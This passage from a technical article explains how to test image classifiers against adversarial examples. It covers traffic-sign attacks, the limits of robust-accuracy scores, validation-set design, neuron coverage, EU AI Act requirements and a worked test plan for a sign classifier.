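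Each setting had only ten runs, so a result with no violations is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. The simulation also treated each missed frame as independent. On a real road, the same glare or viewing angle may affect many frames in a row, which would make the car more likely to lose track of a sign than these averages suggest.

Tests on real cars found a stronger form of memory. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from four popular car models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. That is a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Part of the difference arises because the researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they had to rely on transfer. But one car's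 sign recognition failed every time under an attack that had transferred less than 20% of the time in the original experiments.

The researchers found that these cars commonly remember a sign, once they have detected it, until they drive past it. To hide a sign, an attacker must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, the attacker needs to succeed only once. If an attack works with probability a at each of k independent moments, the chances are

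hiding a real sign: aᵏ

creating a false one: 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ.

With ten moments, the results are very different.

| Success at each moment | Hiding a real sign | Creating a false one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost certain |

If a car keeps a record of every sign its classifier detects, a classifier that resists an attack nine times out of ten would be excellent protection against attacks that hide signs, because a sign missed once can still be detected on another attempt and recorded. The same classifier would be poor protection against attacks that create false signs, because the car would also record a single false detection.

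Other sensors help only if they measure something relevant and fail at different times. Radar can confirm that a vehicle is ahead, but it can't read a speed limit sign. Suppose a camera misses 10% of pedestrians and a second sensor misses 1%. If the failures are independent, both miss the same person 0.1% of the time. If the camera also misses everyone the second sensor misses, the figure is 1%, the same as for the second sensor alone.

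Human review has a similar limit. If a filter sends a moderator only the pictures it flags, the moderator can correct false alarms but never sees the pictures the filter wrongly accepted. A driver can correct a car that misses a stop sign only if the driver is watching and has time to brake.

An accident rate therefore depends on several quantities that a robustness test doesn't measure. As a rough model, the rate of harm from attacks is

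q · e · s · h,

where q and e are again the share of altered inputs and the error rate on them, s is the chance that the rest of the system fails to correct the error, and h is the chance that an uncorrected error hurts someone. Robust accuracy gives an estimate of e alone, and only for the kind of change tested.

Suppose a traffic sign classifier has a robust accuracy of 60% and attackers alter one sign in a million. Suppose also that the rest of the system fails to correct a tenth of the classifier's errors, and that one uncorrected error in a hundred causes an accident. Attacks then cause four accidents for every 10 billion signs. If the classifier also gets 0.1% of unaltered signs wrong, with the same consequences, those errors cause 10,000 accidents. The robust accuracy of 60% hardly affects safety here, although it sounds alarming. If vandals instead cover signs with a pattern that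 the test didn't include, a classifier with a robust accuracy of 99% could cause far more accidents than its score suggests.

### What a failed test still shows

Despite these limits, a failed test is just as informative about the claim it tests. If a developer says that no change within a stated budget alters a classifier's answer, one counterexample disproves the claim. The tester only has to run the classifier on the altered image and check that the image still shows what it showed before. This doesn't require a random sample, a strong attack or an explanation of the error.

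That last check matters, as the altered CIFAR-10 pictures show, but few failing classifiers would pass because of it. After Bartoldson and colleagues removed all 727 images that they judged invalid, their network, one of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks anyone had trained, still misclassified 1,902 of the remaining 9,273, or about a fifth of the images that people could still recognise.

A failure also counts against any broader claim that includes the tested changes. The developer can reply that nobody will make such changes, or that the rest of the system will catch the errors, but either reply needs evidence. For the stop signs, that evidence would have been simulated drives in which the car always stopped, but those results no longer held once someone redesigned the attack.

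## How to put adversarial cases into a validation set

A counterexample can only disprove a stated claim. Developers who add adversarial images to a validation set without first stating one tend to get a lower accuracy figure that nobody can interpret. The following procedure avoids this.

1. Write down the claim and the threat model. "The classifier is robust" is too vague to fail a test. A testable claim specifies the images, the permitted changes and the error rate that would count as failure. It should also explain why these changes matter, because a test against vandals needs different attacks from a test of worst-case behaviour.
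2. Draw the seed images at random from the kind of images the classifier will meet in use, since statistical limits on the error rate depend on this. Keep the seeds that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. If a network has 95% clean accuracy and 45% robust accuracy, dropping those seeds raises the second figure to 47.4%.
3. Make new adversarial examples for each version of the model. Images that fooled an old version are only a transfer attack on the new one, and transfer attacks usually find fewer errors than direct ones. The attack itself also needs checking, because a weak one makes any model look robust.
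4. Ask people whether the labels still hold. Show them the altered images without the originals, and mix in some unaltered images to measure how often they make mistakes anyway. Decide in advance how much disagreement will disqualify an image, and report how many images this removes.
5. Keep a final set out of training and tuning. This applies to the seeds as well as the altered images, because a network that trains on an altered photograph has in effect seen the original. Photographs of the same object should all go into the same set. Developers can use adversarial errors to decide when to stop training, as Goodfellow and colleagues did, but they then need other images for the final result.
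6. Report each category of test separately, with the number of seeds, the attack and its settings.

### Why a single score misleads

Suppose a validation set mixes ordinary and adversarial images, and a is the share that are adversarial. The overall accuracy is

(1 − a) · clean accuracy + a · robust accuracy.

The tester chooses a, so the tester also partly chooses the result. The table shows this for two made-up networks.

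| Adversarial share of the test | Network A (95% clean, 45% robust) | Network B (88% clean, 60% robust) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 85.2% |
| 50% | 70% | 74% |

Network A can score 90% or 70% depending on a, the share of adversarial images in the test. This share also determines which network scores higher, and B overtakes A once adversarial images make up about 32% of the test.

A pooled score would be a fair estimate of accuracy in use if the share of altered images in the validation set matched the share the classifier will receive. Developers rarely know that second share, and attackers can change it. If clean and robust accuracy are reported separately, readers can calculate the pooled score for whatever share they expect. An average over different kinds of adversarial image, such as pixel changes, rotations and stickers, has the same problem because it depends on how many of each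 the tester included.

### Estimating ordinary error from adversarial examples

The one sound way to include adversarial examples in an estimate of ordinary error is to give each one a weight that cancels the effect of the attack. Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári developed this method in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (2019) to check whether developers had tuned their models too closely to a public test set. Thousands of researchers may use the same test images to decide which models to keep, and the models they keep may do better on those images than on new ones.

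Let g be an attack that turns an image x into g(x). The method requires three things of it:

- It must not change the true label.
- It must leave alone any image that the classifier already gets wrong.
- It may only turn an image into another that is equally likely to occur.

For m test images, the weighted estimate of the error rate is

(1/m) · Σᵢ 1{f(g(xᵢ)) ≠ yᵢ} · w(g(xᵢ)), with w(x) = 1/(1 + n(x)),

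where n(x) is the number of other images that the attack would turn into x.

Suppose only four images exist, A, B, C and D, all equally likely, and the classifier gets only A wrong. Its true error rate is 25%. The attack turns B and C into A but fails on D. The classifier now errs on three images out of four, and all three are A. Because A appears three times as often as it did before the attack, each error on it gets a weight of 1/3. The estimate is therefore 3/4 × 1/3 = 25%, which matches the true error rate.

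The weighted estimate also varies less from one random test set to another. In this case its variance is a ninth of the ordinary estimate's, so a ninth as many images would give the same precision. The reduction is this large because the attack succeeds on most of the images that the classifier gets right.

Now suppose the test set contains only B, C and D, and the developer kept adjusting the classifier until it got every test image right. The ordinary test error is zero. The attack still turns B and C into A, so the weighted estimate is 2/3 × 1/3, or about 22%. Both estimates are unbiased only if the classifier and the test set are independent, so a gap this large is evidence that they aren't.

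For ImageNet, Werpachowski and colleagues used shifts of up to five pixels in each direction, which gives 120 possible shifts. If any shift caused an error, the attack picked the one that made the classifier most confident in a wrong label. One such shift made the classifier label a weighing machine a "toaster". To find n(x), they checked which neighbouring images the attack would have moved to x.

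They first tried the method on the VGG16 network's 1.27 million training images, which they knew weren't independent of the network. The method detected the dependence with 99.9994% confidence. On the ImageNet test set it found no sign of dependence, either for VGG16 or for 120 separately trained copies of ResNet-50. This is only mild reassurance, because the method also found none in a sample of training images about the size of the test set.

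The second and third conditions rule out most of the attacks that testers normally use. To apply the weights to PGD, a tester would have to work out which other images PGD would turn into the same adversarial image, and how likely each one was. Even shifts don't qualify on MNIST or CIFAR-10, because the objects in those datasets are centred, which makes off-centre images less likely. Werpachowski and colleagues describe finding stronger attacks with computable weights as the hardest part of the problem. The method is a useful check on an overused test set, but a developer who wants to know how well a classifier withstands attacks still needs the unweighted robust accuracy.

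### Five kinds of adversarial test

Fresh attacks are only one way to collect difficult cases. The alternatives find different errors, and each can be unfair to some models.

| Test | What it can find | How it becomes outdated or unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Stored adversarial images | An old failure that has returned | Developers can train on them, and they are hardest for the model that the attacker used |
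| Fresh attacks on each version | Errors near the seed images in the current model | The attack may not suit a new design, which favours models with masked gradients |
| Unaltered photographs that a chosen model gets wrong | Natural failures that many models share | Scores rise quickly as models improve, and the chosen model and its relatives start at a disadvantage |
| Cases that people create to fool a model | Mistakes that a person can think of but a pixel search can't reach | They reflect one model's weaknesses and the contributors' ideas |
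| Edits to one meaningful feature | Reliance on something that shouldn't matter, such as the background | Testers must choose features to edit, and the editing software can leave traces of its own |

Stored adversarial images take little compute to reuse and make tests repeatable, so they are good for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old fault. They are a poor way to compare models, because a network can do well on images made to fool another network and still fail on images made specifically to fool it, as Szegedy and colleagues showed with altered digits.

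Filtering unaltered photographs introduces a similar bias, as ImageNet-A showed. The failures are real photographs, so such images can occur, but their share of the filtered set doesn't indicate how common they are in use.

People can find errors that no standard attack is designed to find, as the users of Not Hotdog did. Testers can type questions into a language model and keep the ones it gets wrong. They should then have other people answer those questions, because a question the model gets wrong may just be ambiguous. It also helps to write cases against several models, since a set based on one model's mistakes will mostly make the others look better than they are.

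Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, describe a way to automate tests of meaningful features. They start with a rule that a driving network should follow, such as not accelerating when a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. They take images on which the network follows the rule, and use an image-editing model to change something that shouldn't matter. For each feature, they edit 100 images ten times each.

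When the edit turned the vehicle ahead green, the network broke the rule in 39.7% of tests. The figure was 11.3% for blue vehicles and 10.5% for trucks. A second model compared the failing images with the originals and described the differences. This revealed features nobody had listed, such as the colour teal. These results are easier to act on than a pixel pattern, because a developer can collect more pictures of green vehicles.

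The edited images need checking because a careless edit could remove the vehicle that the rule is about. Automatic checks found that 93.4% of the images still met the rule's conditions. For a rule about accelerating at a green light, only 84.3% passed when the edit changed the whole background, and the network broke the rule in 63.7% of those tests. At least 48% of the tests were therefore valid failures, even if the network broke the rule on every invalid image. Mozumder and colleagues looked at some of the rejected images and thought the checks were too strict.

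Part of this failure rate may still come from the editing. The network learned to drive from a simulator's images, so it could be reacting to how the editing model draws a background rather than to what the background contains. The reported overall failure rate of 16.3% also excludes several combinations of rule and feature that caused no failures.

### Neuron coverage

Testers also want to know when they have tested enough. For ordinary software, they often measure coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run. A line that no test has run could contain any error, so low coverage is a clear warning. Neuron coverage applies the same idea to a network:

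neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test)/(all neurons).

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on this approach, which began in 2017. A typical method alters seed images repeatedly and keeps the versions that raise coverage, on the assumption that exploring more of a network's behaviour makes finding errors more likely. Guo and colleagues list the relationship between coverage and the actual goals of testing as an open problem.

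The two-unit network used to explain verification shows why the assumption can fail. The image (0.6, 0.4) activates the first unit and (0.4, 0.6) activates the second, so these two tests reach 100% neuron coverage with a threshold of zero. The network labels both images "plain" but labels (0.7, 0.3) "striped". If that image should also be "plain", the two tests miss the error despite full coverage. A unit counts as covered after it activates at a single value, but the network's label depends on the values of all its units together.

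Researchers have proposed finer measures, such as Neural Coverage (NLC) from 2023, which uses the variance of each neuron's output and how the outputs vary together, with no threshold. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) criticise NLC in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* because adding tests can lower the coverage. For example, if two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

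The measure's developers kept the score from falling by ignoring any test that would lower it, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. The final score is 62.5 if the outputs of 5 and −5 come first and 100 if they come last. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same ImageNet test images 20 times, and for one network the lowest score was 10.42% below the highest. The measure also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

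Their more general criticism is of how researchers evaluate coverage measures. Most studies check that a measure gives a higher score to a set of adversarial examples than to ordinary test images, on the grounds that adversarial examples reveal more faults. Kim and colleagues reply that coverage is different from fault-finding, since a thousand adversarial examples might all exploit the same weakness and leave most of the network's normal behaviour untested. Researchers who rely on this check could therefore choose the wrong measure. Kim and colleagues recommend that a test set include ordinary, borderline, unusual and adversarial cases.

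They also tested the assumption that adversarial changes are useless unless they alter the label. They made 101 faulty versions of CIFAR-10 networks by planting mistakes that developers typically make, then counted how many each test set could detect. The ordinary images detected 44, and the same kind of images with harmless adversarial changes detected 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it counts against the assumption that they must be worse. Detecting planted faults is also a more sensible standard for coverage measures, because it includes more than one kind of failure.

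### Choosing which images to label

Testers often have many unlabelled inputs but can afford to label only a few. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 ways to choose which ones to label. Their tests used digits, film reviews, Android apps and steering angles, including versions with adversarial changes and other shifts in the data. They chose 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs at a time.

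The table shows averages over the 22 classification settings, where the average number of chosen inputs was 125. The last column is the gap between accuracy on the chosen inputs and accuracy on the whole set.

| How the method chooses inputs | Errors found | Gap in estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 15.6 | 1.97 points |
| Internal responses least like those to training data (DSA) | 105.1 | 73.07 points |
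| Least confident answers (DeepGini) | 59.1 | 35.87 points |
| Highest neuron coverage | 8.6 | 13.8 points |

The best method for finding errors was the worst for estimating accuracy, because a test set with too many errors makes the model seem less accurate than it is. A method that avoids errors biases the estimate in the other direction. Testers who want to both find errors and estimate accuracy should label two sets, one chosen at random and one chosen by a search, and report the results separately.

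Neuron coverage found fewer errors than random choice on both tasks here. But on steering angles, it found 66.1 errors on average, compared with 38.3 for random choice. So coverage can help find errors in some networks, but a tester can't assume it will.

Four of the methods were designed to estimate accuracy, and none did better than random choice on the classification tasks. Zhang and colleagues seem to have calculated accuracy directly from the chosen inputs. This may understate the performance of methods that deliberately sample some inputs more often and need weights to correct for it. Random choice needs no weights, which is a good reason to use it for the main accuracy figure.

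### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act makes robustness a legal requirement for the systems it classes as high-risk (European Commission, *Article 15*). Paragraph 4 covers unintended failures. It requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and permits backup or fail-safe plans for this purpose. Paragraph 5 requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, and it names adversarial examples among them. Providers must also state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use.

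The article doesn't specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a pass mark. Paragraph 2 instead asks the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The words "where appropriate" also let providers argue that adversarial examples don't matter for their product. A written threat model would at least let others examine that argument.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that this leaves providers unsure how to comply. They object that the rules contain no metrics or acceptable limits, and that the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted gives just a general overview of methods for neural networks. They suggest that every assessment should specify which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes it must withstand. In a video filter for children, for example, wrongly showing a harmful video is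 worse than wrongly hiding a harmless one, so a drop in overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They want general standards to set the shared terms and more specific ones to cover each field.

The Act has a good reason not to set one number for every system, since a limit of 8/255 per pixel value doesn't apply to a system that reads job applications. But without requirements for the test itself, a provider can choose a weak attack and report a high score. The standards could require providers to disclose the threat model, the attack and the results by category without setting the same pass mark for every product.

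Those standards are late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (June 2026), which amends the Act, cites the delay as one reason compliance has been harder than expected. It also narrows the term "safety component", which helps decide whether a system is high-risk. A system would count as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and not if it only offers the user convenience or assistance.

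In the United States, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides common terms for later standards and practice guides, rather than a test that a product must pass. Its taxonomy is still useful for writing a threat model. It divides attacks on predictive systems into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and adversarial examples are evasion attacks. A classifier can do well on every adversarial example in a validation set even if someone has tampered with its training data, so the set tests only part of the classifier's security.

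According to Christensen and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers in its concept paper to provide measurable limits on how much worse a model may do on new data, check the model against formal requirements, and show that it behaves stably throughout its intended operating conditions, including rare and extreme ones. Christensen and colleagues add that statistical testing alone can't meet these objectives, because no finite test set can cover a large input space. Developers have shown that some systems, including one that classifies runway signs, can fit conventional aviation processes at moderate levels of risk, but higher levels require additional methods designed for AI.

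All of these requirements concern a system in its intended conditions, so a developer has to define those conditions before choosing a perturbation budget.

### A test plan for a traffic-sign classifier

Suppose a company must choose between two versions of a classifier that reads traffic signs from a car's camera. Cars mostly come under separate vehicle-approval law, so the company would use Article 15 more as a guide than as a direct obligation. It could proceed as follows.

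The company first states its claim that the classifier makes a dangerous error on fewer than one unaltered sign in 500. A dangerous error is one that could make the car drive too fast or fail to stop. The threat model is a vandal who can put stickers on up to a tenth of a sign's surface and can query the classifier by buying a car, but can't change the camera's files. The company also tests small pixel changes to measure worst-case behaviour, though it doesn't expect vandals to make them.

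The team then collects seed images from test drives on roads that contributed no training data. It draws signs at random and uses only one image of each to avoid near-duplicates. It collects enough images for several final sets, so that each future version of the classifier can be tested on a new one. The team uses a separate development set to choose the attack settings and fix problems.

The final set has five categories:

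- 3,000 unaltered signs, drawn at random. If the classifier makes one dangerous error, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.16%, which meets the claim. With two errors the limit is 0.21%, which doesn't. The pass condition is therefore at most one.
- 500 extra signs from rainy nights, because the random sample contains too few of them to measure accuracy in those conditions.
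- 1,000 signs with pixel changes of up to 4/255. The team runs AutoAttack on each version and adds an adaptive attack if the classifier cleans up its images first.
- 300 signs with sticker patterns that the team designs against each version using only its answers. Software adds the stickers to the images. The team also prints 20 of the patterns and films them on a closed road, because printing and distance can change how they look.
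- 500 signs with edits to one feature, such as snow, faded paint or the background.

Three people label each altered sign without seeing the original. If fewer than two of them give the original label, the team removes the image from the results for both versions and draws a replacement. At five seconds per label, checking the 1,800 altered signs for one version takes the three people about seven and a half hours combined.

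The team keeps old failures in a separate list and reruns them after every update. They don't count towards any accuracy figure, since the team has already used them to improve the classifier.

The results might look like this.

| Category | Signs | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3,000 | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Dangerous errors on unaltered signs | 3,000 | 1 | 3 |
| Rainy nights | 500 | 96% | 93% |
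| Small pixel changes | 1,000 | 41% | 63% |
| Stickers | 300 | 70% | 72% |
| Edited features | 500 | 90% | 88% |

Pooling all 5,300 signs would give version 1 an accuracy of 85.4% and version 2 89.0%. Version 2 would score higher because of its results on pixel changes, which a vandal can't make under the threat model. Version 2 fails the condition for dangerous errors and misreads 35 signs on rainy nights, compared with 20 for version 1. The six-sign difference on stickers is too small to matter.

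The company should therefore choose version 1, but it isn't ready to be sold. Stickers still made it misread 90 of 300 signs, and the threat model includes vandals who can use them. The company has to make the classifier more resistant to stickers, or show in test drives that the car still drives safely when the classifier misreads a sign.
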